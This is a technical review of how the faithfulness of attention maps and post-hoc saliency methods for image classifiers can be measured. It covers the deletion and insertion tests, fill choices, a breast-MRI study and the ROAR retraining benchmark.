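# Can the interpretability of attention-based image classifiers and post-hoc saliency methods be measured?

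## Attention maps, saliency maps and what measuring them would mean

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "boat" or "horse". Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and people cannot learn why a network labeled a particular photograph "boat" by inspecting those numbers. Researchers have therefore developed saliency maps, which are heat maps, usually laid over the photograph, that score each pixel or region by its importance to the model's output. Some classifiers produce such a map while computing the label, through a mechanism called attention. For others, a separate procedure computes the map afterwards. There are many methods of both kinds, and two of them can mark quite different parts of the same photograph. There is no agreed way to tell which map is better.

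### From pixels to class scores

The last step is the same in nearly every design. The network computes one number per class, the class score $S_c$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_{c'} \exp S_{c'}}$$

Designs differ in how they get from pixels to scores. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels inside a small window, and its results at all window positions form a grid, the feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The next layer applies new filters to those feature maps, and so on through the network. Early filters respond to things like edges, late ones to things like parts of objects. The grid also gets coarser along the way: in VGG, a much-used family of convolutional networks, the last feature maps are only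 14 cells by 14. In the simplest designs the network then averages each feature map over all its cells and adds up the averages with learned weights:

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k$$

Here $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map, $w_k^c$ is its weight for class $c$, and $Z$ is the number of cells in the map. Each cell still corresponds to a place in the photograph, which makes a heat map possible.

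The vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, first cuts the image into square patches. An image of $H \times W$ pixels gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches of $P \times P$ pixels, so a 224-by-224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. The network turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), adds information about its position, and puts an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The class token doesn't correspond to any part of the image. The network computes the class scores from this token's final value alone, so anything in the image can affect the label only through that token.

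It gets there by attention, which is a weighted average. From every vector the network computes three others: a query, a key and a value. It compares each query with all the keys, passes the results through softmax, and uses them as weights for averaging the values:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^\top}{\sqrt{D}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = Av$$

$D$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Each row of $A$ holds positive weights that sum to one and give the share that one vector takes from each of the others. A transformer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel in every layer. The smallest model in the paper has 12 heads in each of 12 layers, so it produces 144 grids of attention weights for a single photograph. A head can draw on any part of the image, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers already drew on most of it.

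### Two routes to a heat map

An attention model is a classifier with a built-in attention mechanism, either a vision transformer or a convolutional network with an added attention layer. An attention map is a saliency map read from the weights the model uses to combine image regions.

The added layer is the simpler case. The ordinary network averages all cells equally, while the attention layer gives cell $l$ a weight $a_l$ and computes $\sum_l a_l v_l$, where $v_l$ is the cell's value vector. The map is these weights drawn as a grid. If the class score is a linear function of the weighted average, cell $l$ contributes $a_l \,(w_c \cdot v_l)$ to it, where $w_c$ is the classifier's weight vector for class $c$. The map shows only $a_l$, so a cell can have a large weight and add nothing to the score for "boat". *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar,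 2022) therefore goes too far in calling each weight "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is".

The usual attention map is also class-agnostic, meaning it is the same for every label. A class-specific method explains one chosen label, so for a photograph of a dog on a boat, it can give one map for "dog" and another for "boat".

In a vision transformer, the attention map is usually the class token's row of attention weights in the last layer, with one value per patch. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) illustrates the intuition with a picture of a cat, where the class token should draw on the patches that show the head, tail and whiskers. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) published maps of this kind that trace the outlines of objects. They trained the model without labels, so the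 maps cannot explain why it would prefer one label to another. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) adds that class-token attention is noisy even for locating objects. Researchers also have to choose which heads and layers to use, or combine them, for instance with attention rollout, which multiplies the weights across layers.

A post-hoc method computes a saliency map for a trained model without changing the model. Four of them come up again and again.

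**The plain gradient** measures how strongly the class score reacts to a tiny change in each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the largest reaction across the colour channels $k$:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|$$

**Integrated Gradients** adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, typically all black, to the real image $x$. The formula comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*:

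$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Integrated Gradients was designed to fix a problem with the plain gradient. Take a one-input model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the plain method gives the input no importance, even though it is the only thing that changed the output. With a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives the input a score of 1, the whole change in output. In general, its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline, a property called completeness. With a black baseline, however, a perfectly black pixel always scores zero, even if the model relies on it, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero.

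**Grad-CAM** works on the coarse feature maps of a late layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each feature map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to its cells, add up the weighted maps and keep the positive part (the function ReLU sets negative values to zero):

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right), \qquad \alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

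**RISE** needs no access to the inside of the model. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, darken random parts of the image thousands of ways, in principle, and record the output $f$ each time. The importance of pixel $\lambda$ is the average output over the random masks $M$ that leave it visible:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_M\left[\, f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1 \,\right]$$

In practice they draw small random grids, enlarge them smoothly and shift them at random, since sharp-edged masks can upset the classifier by themselves.

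These formulas measure different quantities. The gradient measures how the model's output responds to tiny changes in the image. Integrated Gradients takes the difference between the outputs for the image and for a black image, and divides it among the pixels. RISE averages over the model's outputs for half-hidden copies of the image. Two of the maps can therefore disagree without either being wrong. Researchers need to agree on what a map should be accurate about before they can ask which map is more accurate.

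### Why accuracy has a benchmark and explanation does not

Classifiers themselves are easy to compare. The standard version of ImageNet has about 1.3 million labeled photographs in 1,000 classes. Anyone can run a classifier on pictures kept out of its training and count the errors. The convolutional network of Simonyan and colleagues ranked the right label first for about 60% of such pictures, and the best vision transformer of 2020 did so for 88.55%. These figures can be compared, even though the two networks are built very differently, because the labels do not depend on either network.

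To score a saliency map, one would need a ground truth, the equivalent of a label, recording what the model relied on in that photograph. Almost nobody has such a record. Asking people to write one does not help because, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They write about language models, but their argument also applies to image classifiers. In August 2026, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) still described such ground truth as rarely available outside synthetic settings in *Does Explainability Transfer?*.

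The obvious substitute is to remove the pixels that the map marks as important and see whether the class score falls. The removed pixels must be replaced with a fill, which may be black, the image mean, a blur or an estimate from neighbouring pixels. A photograph with a blacked-out region is out-of-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the images the model was trained on, so the output for it may be a poor guide to the model's normal behaviour. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical test they could think of separated the effects of damage to the image, a faulty model and a faulty attribution method.

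The paper that introduced Integrated Gradients starts from axioms, properties that any acceptable method should have, and shows that Integrated Gradients satisfies them. This is a reasonable way to rule methods out, but it doesn't measure anything. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also points out that each proof of uniqueness for Integrated Gradients fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Selvaraju and colleagues instead compared methods against a map made by covering patches of an image and recording how much the classifier's score changed. Across 2,510 images, Grad-CAM's maps reached a rank correlation of 0.254 with these reference maps, against 0.168 for guided backpropagation, an older gradient method. Both figures are low, and the reference maps are themselves saliency maps that involve a choice of what to cover the patches with.

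### The boat and the water

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) compares two classifiers on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs in 20 classes. One is a deep convolutional network, and the other is a Fisher Vector classifier, an older design that summarises local image texture and applies a linear rule. Both recognise boats well, with average precision (a standard accuracy score) of 77.20% for the deep network and 70.88% for the Fisher Vector classifier. Saliency maps from a post-hoc method called layer-wise relevance propagation placed the relevance on the outline of the boat for the deep network and on the water at the bottom of the picture for the Fisher Vector classifier, which suggests that the two recognise boats in different ways.

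The researchers also compared the classifiers' predictions. The Fisher Vector classifier labelled a photograph of a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane", while the deep network still used the wreck's outline as evidence for a boat. One image is weak evidence, but the test for horses was more tightly controlled. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried a copyright watermark, and the Fisher Vector classifier's maps highlighted it. When the researchers edited the watermark out of a horse picture, this classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". The two classifiers' accuracy scores on horses, 80.45% and 81.60%, had not revealed the problem. According to Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the organisers and entrants of the Pascal VOC competition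 had missed the watermark for years.

For the classifier that recognises a boat from the water, one map of a photograph might mark the water and another the hull. Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model's output depends on, and plausibility is how well it matches what people regard as the relevant evidence. The water map is faithful but not plausible, while the hull map is the reverse. The hull map is more dangerous because it would reassure a user about a classifier that would fail on a boat on a trailer. For the deep network, the hull map is both plausible and faithful. The photograph and label are the same in both cases, so no single annotation of the photograph could be right for both models.

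It is easy to confuse whether a map marks the pixels a classifier relies on with whether it marks the object. Simonyan and colleagues wrote that one can expect the most influential pixels to lie on the object. This is often true, but it is an assumption about the model. Petsiuk and colleagues objected to scoring maps against boxes that people draw around objects, because if a classifier identifies a car by the road beneath it, this method penalizes a map that correctly marks the road.

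People also want a map to be robust, meaning that it changes little when the image is changed slightly. If a faint change to the sky doesn't change the classifier's output, the map should still highlight the water. But a method that highlighted the same central area in every image would be perfectly robust. Another measure, complexity, is how spread out the importance scores are. A small bright spot is easier to read, but if the classifier uses the whole expanse of water, the map should cover all of it.

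An explanation can also be useful to people without being at all faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explanation system for text that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. A similar system for a boat classifier would draw a neat hull when the classifier is right and scattered dots when it is wrong. Because "interpretability" covers all of these properties, two researchers who measure it can be measuring different things.

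### What a valid ranking would require

The question is whether any procedure can rank attention models and post-hoc methods on one scale, and what would make it valid. The boat example shows that faithfulness, the property most of the dispute is about, cannot be scored by human expectation. The procedure also has to work when the model is wrong. If a model classifies a shipwreck as "aeroplane", that prediction also has an explanation, and a test that relies on the correct label cannot assess it.

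Attention maps should be checked with the same faithfulness tests as any post-hoc map, which is how Jacovi and Goldberg treat them. The model does use the attention weights, but the product $a_l \,(w_c \cdot v_l)$ shows that it combines them with other quantities, so the maps are not guaranteed to be faithful.

Attention maps can only be computed on models that have attention, which makes them hard to compare with other saliency maps. If one team scores the attention map of a transformer and another scores Grad-CAM on a convolutional network, any gap between the scores may come from the maps or from the networks. Computing both maps on the same attention model removes that confusion, and Grad-CAM can be adapted to a transformer by arranging the patch vectors as a grid. But an ordinary convolutional network has no attention weights to read, so it can't be used for the same comparison. Even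 among the seven transformer variants that Nishankar and colleagues tested, only one had the class-token attention that their two attention-based methods need. A single scale for all methods would therefore have to compare methods that cannot all run on the same model.

A test's ranking of saliency methods should also not depend on choices unrelated to the maps. If RISE ranks first when removed pixels are filled with black, but Grad-CAM ranks first when they are blurred, the test is partly measuring the effect of the fill. Tests that are supposed to measure faithfulness should rank the methods in a similar order. If this ranking agreement is low, at least one test is measuring something else. High agreement is some evidence that the tests measure faithfulness, but tests that use the same fill can also agree because they share its errors.

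A heat map is far simpler than the network behind it and must leave something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg ask for degrees of faithfulness, perhaps only for particular models or kinds of input. A measure of degree still needs known cases to check it against, and the watermark is one. When the Fisher Vector classifier's label for a horse picture depends on the watermark, a faithfulness test fails if it scores a map of the horse above a map of the watermark.

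## Deletion and insertion: removing the pixels a map calls important

The researchers who suspected that the classifier relied on the horse watermark confirmed it by editing the watermark out and seeing the label change. The most common test of saliency maps automates this check. A program removes an image's pixels in the order the map ranks them, most important first, and records the class probability as it goes. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall early.

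### From flipped digits to photographs

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach et al., 2015), which introduced the method behind the boat and horse maps, describes an early version of the deletion test. Bach and colleagues used a network that recognised 99.2% of the digits in MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. They coded white as −1 and black as 1, so multiplying a pixel's value by −1 flipped it. The network's score for the correct digit fell sharply when they flipped the pixels with the highest relevance scores first, but very slowly when they flipped pixels with scores near zero.

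Some of the highest-scoring pixels were on the blank background. Flipping them turned a 3 into an 8, because the gaps on the left side of a 3 distinguish it from an 8. A test that compared the map with the outline of the digit would have counted these pixels as errors.

Flipping pixels suits images of digits because nearly every pixel is black or white, so a flipped pixel still has an ordinary value. Pixels in photographs have no clear opposite value. Bach and colleagues warned that a gray box may hide a flower well but will not hide a gray road or a koala's fur.

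Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, adapted the procedure to photographs. They replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, starting with the square that the map ranked highest. They chose random colours because they wanted a region to count as relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. Their measure is the average drop over the first $L$ removals:

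$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals, $f$ is the classifier's score, and the angle brackets denote an average over all images. A larger value is better. They stopped after removing 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, because they cared only about the top of the ranking.

On 5,040 images from each of three data sets, layer-wise relevance propagation did best, an older method called deconvolution came second, and the plain gradient came last. Bach was a co-author, so the team was testing its own method, though they argued that the test does not share that method's assumptions. On one data set, the gradient maps did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues attributed this to the classifier's training on a different collection of photographs, which meant that even the unaltered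 images were out-of-distribution for it.

### The deletion and insertion curves

The version in use today comes from Petsiuk and colleagues, who published it together with RISE. Deletion works as follows:

1. Compute the saliency map for the predicted class and sort the pixels from highest to lowest score.
2. Record the class probability $p_0$ for the untouched image.
3. Replace the top-ranked batch of pixels with the fill, run the classifier again and record $p_1$.
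4. Repeat with the next batch until none of the original image is left.
5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

With $n$ batches of equal size, the area is

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{p_{k-1} + p_k}{2}$$

A low area under the deletion curve is good because it means the probability fell early. Insertion starts from an image of only fill and restores the original pixels, also from the highest-ranked down, so a high area is good. Both scores depend only on the order of the pixels, which is a weakness.

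Petsiuk and colleagues used different fills for the two tests. For deletion they set pixels to a constant value, because a good classifier can often guess what a small blurred region contained. For insertion they started from a blurred image to avoid sharp edges, explaining that a classifier may take an oval region on a plain background for a balloon. They also noted that the blurred start gave every method a higher score. They wrote that in deletion "the aim is to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". This aim doesn't suit a test of evidence well, because a classifier can be fooled while the evidence is still in the picture.

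On ImageNet, with the convolutional network ResNet50, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. RISE did better on both tests, but some of its lead in deletion may come from computing its maps by darkening pixels to zero, which is also how the deletion test removes them.

### Two maps and two fills

A small invented example shows how much the fill can matter. An image has four patches, A, B, C and D. Map 1 ranks them in that order, and map 2 ranks them in reverse. The classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 for the full image and 0.10 once all four patches are removed.

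| Fill | Removal order | Probability after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Map 1: A, B, C, D | 0.90, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Black | Map 2: D, C, B, A | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.575 |
| Blur | Map 1: A, B, C, D | 0.90, 0.85, 0.75, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.675 |
| Blur | Map 2: D, C, B, A | 0.90, 0.70, 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.50 |

In the first row, the two end values each count half, so the area is (0.45 + 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.35. Map 1 scores better with the black fill and map 2 scores better with the blur, although the image, the classifier and the maps are the same.

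The disagreement is mostly about patch A. Blacking it out lowers the probability by 0.50, while blurring it lowers the probability by only 0.05. A may show open water, which the classifier recognises by its colour. Blurring preserves that colour, so the black fill would give the correct result. Or A may show empty sky, and the black square may lower the probability because it looks like an object, in which case the blur would give the correct result. The curves are identical in both cases, so we can't use them to determine which explanation is true.

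Insertion doesn't settle which map is better either. If both tests use the same fill, restoring the patches in map 1's order produces the same images as deleting them in map 2's order, but in reverse. Map 1's insertion area therefore equals map 2's deletion area. With the fills that Petsiuk and colleagues chose, a constant for deletion and a blur for insertion, map 1 scores better on deletion (0.35 against 0.575, where lower is better) and map 2 scores better on insertion (0.675 against 0.50, where higher is better).

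Researchers use the name "deletion" for tests that fill in the removed pixels differently. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) describes a deletion test on 500 images that replaces 1.8% of the pixels at a time with a heavily blurred version. Scores from that test can't be compared with scores from one that used black.

### Lost evidence or a strange image

The main objection to deletion is that the altered images are out-of-distribution. When the probability falls, the classifier may have lost the evidence it was using, or it may be reacting to the blacked-out pixels. The area under the curve combines the two effects, so a map could score well because its order of removal distorts the image quickly.

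*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) demonstrates the problem by including a random order of removal in a comparison of well-known saliency methods. Random removal takes out isolated pixels all over the image, which damages it in a very unnatural way. The study concludes that both the isolation of these pixels and the information in them contribute to the drop. A method that produces speckled maps could benefit from the same effect.

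A more natural fill does not fully solve this. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, includes a pixel-flipping experiment that replaced removed pixels with estimates from neighbouring ones. The curve for Integrated Gradients fell by far the most steeply at first, then levelled off. The review connects this to adversarial examples, which are images with changes that a person would hardly notice but that fool a network. If that is right, Integrated Gradients found the pixels where changes most easily disrupt the network's output, which may not be the pixels the network normally relies on.

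*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of fills covered here. It ran deletion on more than 15 saliency methods with 11 fills, including black, the image mean, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the fill, for both ResNet50 and a vision transformer.

They also showed that the problem arises in a linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where it can be worked out by hand. Setting pixel $i$ to zero changes the output by $-w_i x_i$, so the best order of removal follows the product $w_i x_i$. Integrated Gradients, RISE and two other methods rank the pixels this way, so they are optimal. If the test instead adds random noise to the pixel, the expected change depends on $w_i$ alone, and the plain gradient and a smoothed version of it become optimal. A linear model applies the same rule to every image, however unusual,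 so the best method changes here only because zeroing a pixel and adding noise to it measure different effects. Solving the out-of-distribution problem would therefore not settle which effect to measure.

For real networks, Picard and colleagues looked for a fill that removes information while keeping the image close to the training data. They measured information removal by how far the network's class scores shrank, and closeness by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. No existing fill did well on both measures, and fills that removed more information produced images farther from the training data.

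Realistic fills can also restore the evidence that deletion is meant to remove. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them. An image generator will replace a deleted snowy background with more snow, and it will replace a deleted dog with snow too. The classifier's evidence never disappears, so a map that correctly marks the snow gets a bad score.

Picard and colleagues proposed making a separate fill for each classifier, using an artificial image that produces activations close to zero just before the final layer. This gave a better compromise than the other fills. But an image that has this effect in one network does not have it in another, so scores are harder to compare between models. Another remedy is to retrain the classifier on the altered images, but this changes the model under study.

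### Why deletion and insertion disagree

Deletion starts from the real photograph, and a good map brings the probability down while most of the photograph is still there. Insertion starts from pure fill. Picard and colleagues estimated that about 80% of the insertion score comes from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score comes from images fairly close to the training data. Insertion rankings were much more stable across fills. Picard and colleagues attribute this to the same methods doing well whatever the fill, because they get the classifier out of its strange starting state in the fewest steps, so the stability may not count in insertion's favour.

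The shape of a map also affects its scores. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it stays near the original image, and reports that sharp maps do better in deletion while spread-out maps do better in insertion. That would help explain the strong insertion scores of RISE, whose maps are smooth. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), one of nine explanation methods tested on 200 bird photographs came second in deletion and last in insertion. The methods do not all belong to the same classifier, so the maps may not be the only cause.

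Even with a perfect fill, deletion and insertion would sometimes disagree, because deletion measures whether the marked pixels are necessary for the label and insertion measures whether they are sufficient. For example, a photograph might show two boats, either of which is enough for the label "boat". A map that ranks the whole left boat first and then the right one does well in insertion, since the label returns as soon as the left boat is complete, but badly in deletion, since the right boat keeps the probability high. If another map ranks the two bows first, deleting them may make both boats unrecognizable to the classifier early on, but inserting them doesn't make either boat recognizable again.

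Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show formally that scores of these two kinds can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In their view, faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement, so anyone who picks one score has to justify the choice by what the explanation is for. That seems right for the two boats, but it doesn't help with the black square in the sky, where both fills are meant to measure the same thing and at least one of them fails.

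### A test on breast scans

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested how much the method of removal matters for a vision transformer. They used the public part of the ODELIA Breast MRI Challenge data, which has 1,022 scans of single breasts labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They split the scans by patient into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. Each MRI scan is a stack of slices. In their classifier, a vision transformer turns each slice into a vector, and a second transformer combines these vectors into one prediction.

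They computed all seven kinds of map on this one classifier. Two are ordinary attention maps: the attention weights of the last layer, and attention rollout. Both are class-agnostic. The other five use gradients of a class score and are class-specific:

- Grad-SAM weights the attention maps by their gradients.
- Gradient Attention Rollout includes the gradients in the rollout.
- GMAR uses gradients to weight the attention heads before the rollout, in two variants that gave nearly the same results.
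- Grad-CAM works as described earlier.
- HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, where Grad-CAM first averages the gradients.

The team removed patches in four ways. "Black" and "white" replaced them with values far below or above anything in the test scans. Minimum intensity replaced them with the darkest value in the scan itself. Attention masking instead blocked the chosen patches inside the attention computation, so that they got zero weight and the remaining patches shared the total. The classifier computed its output as if the removed patches had never been in the sequence.

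The team removed patches in steps of 5%, computed the deletion area for each scan, and averaged the results so that each of the three classes counted equally. A lower average is better.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Minimum intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
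| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR (first variant) | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black masking, the test is close to useless because the methods score between 0.346 and 0.358, random removal scores 0.355, and the 95% confidence intervals all overlap. If the classifier's output stopped depending on the scan, its probabilities would average about 0.33 over the three classes. The scores are close to this, so the first few black patches probably destroyed the prediction wherever they fell. With attention masking, the best methods score 0.336 against 0.512 for random removal, and the intervals are far apart.

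In Poolpol and colleagues' results, the way patches are removed strongly affects how far the methods score from random removal, but it affects their ranking less than the paper concludes. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout lead under all four ways of removing patches, and HiResCAM is always last. The two leaders swap places, but by margins well inside the confidence intervals. The best method's distance from random removal is 0.009 with black, 0.077 with white, 0.153 with minimum intensity and 0.176 with attention masking. Replacing black, a value the scan cannot contain, with the scan's own darkest value therefore closes most of the gap between black and attention masking.

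Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled of the four, and it does avoid adding strange objects to the scan. But a classifier trained on complete scans has not seen sequences with missing patches either, so its output may still be unusual. Convolutional networks also have no attention computation in which to block a patch, so the technique can't be used to compare all classifiers on one scale. A wide gap between the methods and random removal is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the methods are ranked correctly.

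The study also addresses a difficulty in comparing class-agnostic attention maps with class-specific gradient-based maps. Deletion tracks the probability of one class, and a class-specific map has information about that class which an attention map lacks. To even this out, the team made class-agnostic versions of the gradient methods by averaging their maps over the three classes and using absolute gradients. These are the deletion areas with attention masking:

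| Method | Class-specific | Class-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| GMAR (first variant) | 0.445 | 0.444 |
| Last-layer attention | none | 0.407 |
| Attention rollout | none | 0.413 |

The attention maps score clearly worse than the best class-specific methods, but last-layer attention is level with the best class-agnostic version and well ahead of Grad-CAM's. In insertion, the two attention maps scored 0.562 and 0.565, close to the best class-agnostic result of 0.568. Poolpol and colleagues infer that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from class information. The results for Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout fit this explanation, but the other three gradient methods' scores hardly changed when their maps were made class-agnostic. The averaging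 used to make maps class-agnostic may also have damaged Grad-CAM, whose class-agnostic version is barely better than random removal. The team does not claim that averaging is the best way to do this.

The study covers only one task, one architecture and 116 test scans. The classifier's accuracy was only 0.57, and it found 53% of the malignant cases. Poolpol and colleagues argue that a map should be faithful to the model however good the model is. That is true, but a classifier that is often unsure has less room for its probability to fall, and the ranking might differ for a stronger one. The paper also gives two values for the first GMAR variant in what appears to be the same test, 0.412 in one table and 0.445 in another, so small differences in the middle of the ranking deserve little weight.

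Looking at the maps would have been a poor way to predict their deletion scores. In a malignant example, all the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion, but their scores differed widely. For a scan without a lesion, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout produced visibly different maps with similar scores.

### Still the default in 2026

Despite this, researchers still use deletion and insertion, including well beyond image classification. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) call them common and widely used.

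Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, apply these tests to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model that takes an image and a question and writes an answer. Since there is no single class probability, they track the likelihood the model assigns to its original answer as pixels are removed. They rescale this so that the full image scores 100 and a blank image scores 0. On 1,000 captioned photographs, removing the 30% of pixels each map ranked highest lowered the score to 50 with their own maps, 58 with attention rollout and 74 with raw attention weights.

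The old problem recurs in their insertion results. On another of their data sets, restoring the top 5% of pixels to a blank canvas gave all seven methods a negative score, as low as −12, meaning that the original answer was less likely than with no picture at all. This is probably because a few fragments on a blank canvas are a confusing input, since it is hard to believe that all seven methods picked out misleading pixels.

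The reasons for keeping the test are mostly practical. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted to save the labour of human annotation and to avoid judging a classifier by human expectations. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, also want to avoid judging by human expectations. They concede that the test feeds the model inputs it has never seen, and they report other kinds of test as well. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, adapted deletion to segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, and note that their version needs no retraining. Insertion ranked their methods differently and tended to favour broad maps, so they did not rank the methods by insertion alone.

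Xu, Plumbley and Wang (2026), in *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition*, used the test on a network that identifies speakers from images of sound. They found that under some conditions the test did not distinguish between maps, as with the black patches on the breast scans, and that factors unrelated to the quality of the maps affected the scores. They proposed a modified version to fix these problems.

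Schinagl and colleagues instead trained a second network to produce maps that optimise the areas under the deletion and insertion curves. Training had to include safeguards, such as removing whole regions and varying the grid, partly to stop the network from exploiting single-pixel shortcuts. A network that optimises the score directly will use any way of lowering the probability, including ways unrelated to the classifier's evidence.

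## Retraining the model after removing pixels

In the deletion test, a classifier labels photographs with pixels removed, although it was not trained on such images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed training a new classifier on images with pixels removed and testing that one instead. They called this test ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

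### How ROAR works

For one saliency method and one removal level, say 30%, the procedure is:

1. Train a classifier on the original images.
2. Compute the method's map for every training image and every test image.
3. In each image, replace the 30% of pixels with the highest scores by the mean colour.
4. Train a new classifier of the same design on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
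5. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

Lower accuracy after retraining indicates a better map, because removing the pixels that a good map marks as important should remove the information a classifier needs. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each combination because each run produces a slightly different network.

The experiment used ResNet50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap (47,386 training photographs of birds) and Food-101 (75,750 training photographs of dishes). It compared 18 ways of ranking pixels, removing the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% each time. A companion test kept the top pixels and removed the rest, but it separated the methods poorly. The two tests together required 540 altered data sets and 2,700 trained networks, and few teams have the computing resources for that. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compares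 eight methods at five levels with three runs each, or 120 trainings. To limit the computation, it leaves out ImageNet and uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

Removing a random 90% of the pixels cut the original ImageNet network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but networks retrained on the altered images still reached 63.53%. Missing information therefore accounts for only about 13 of the 76 points that the original network lost. This is strong evidence for the objection that deletion scores partly reflect how strange the altered images are.

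### Methods that did worse than random

These are the accuracies, in percent, after removing 90% of the pixels and retraining:

| Order of removal | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Plain gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
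| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad (gradient) | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

The edge filter marks edges in the photograph without using the network, yet it beat all three basic methods on every data set. The basic methods did little better at lower removal levels, although guided backpropagation narrowly beat the random order at 10%.

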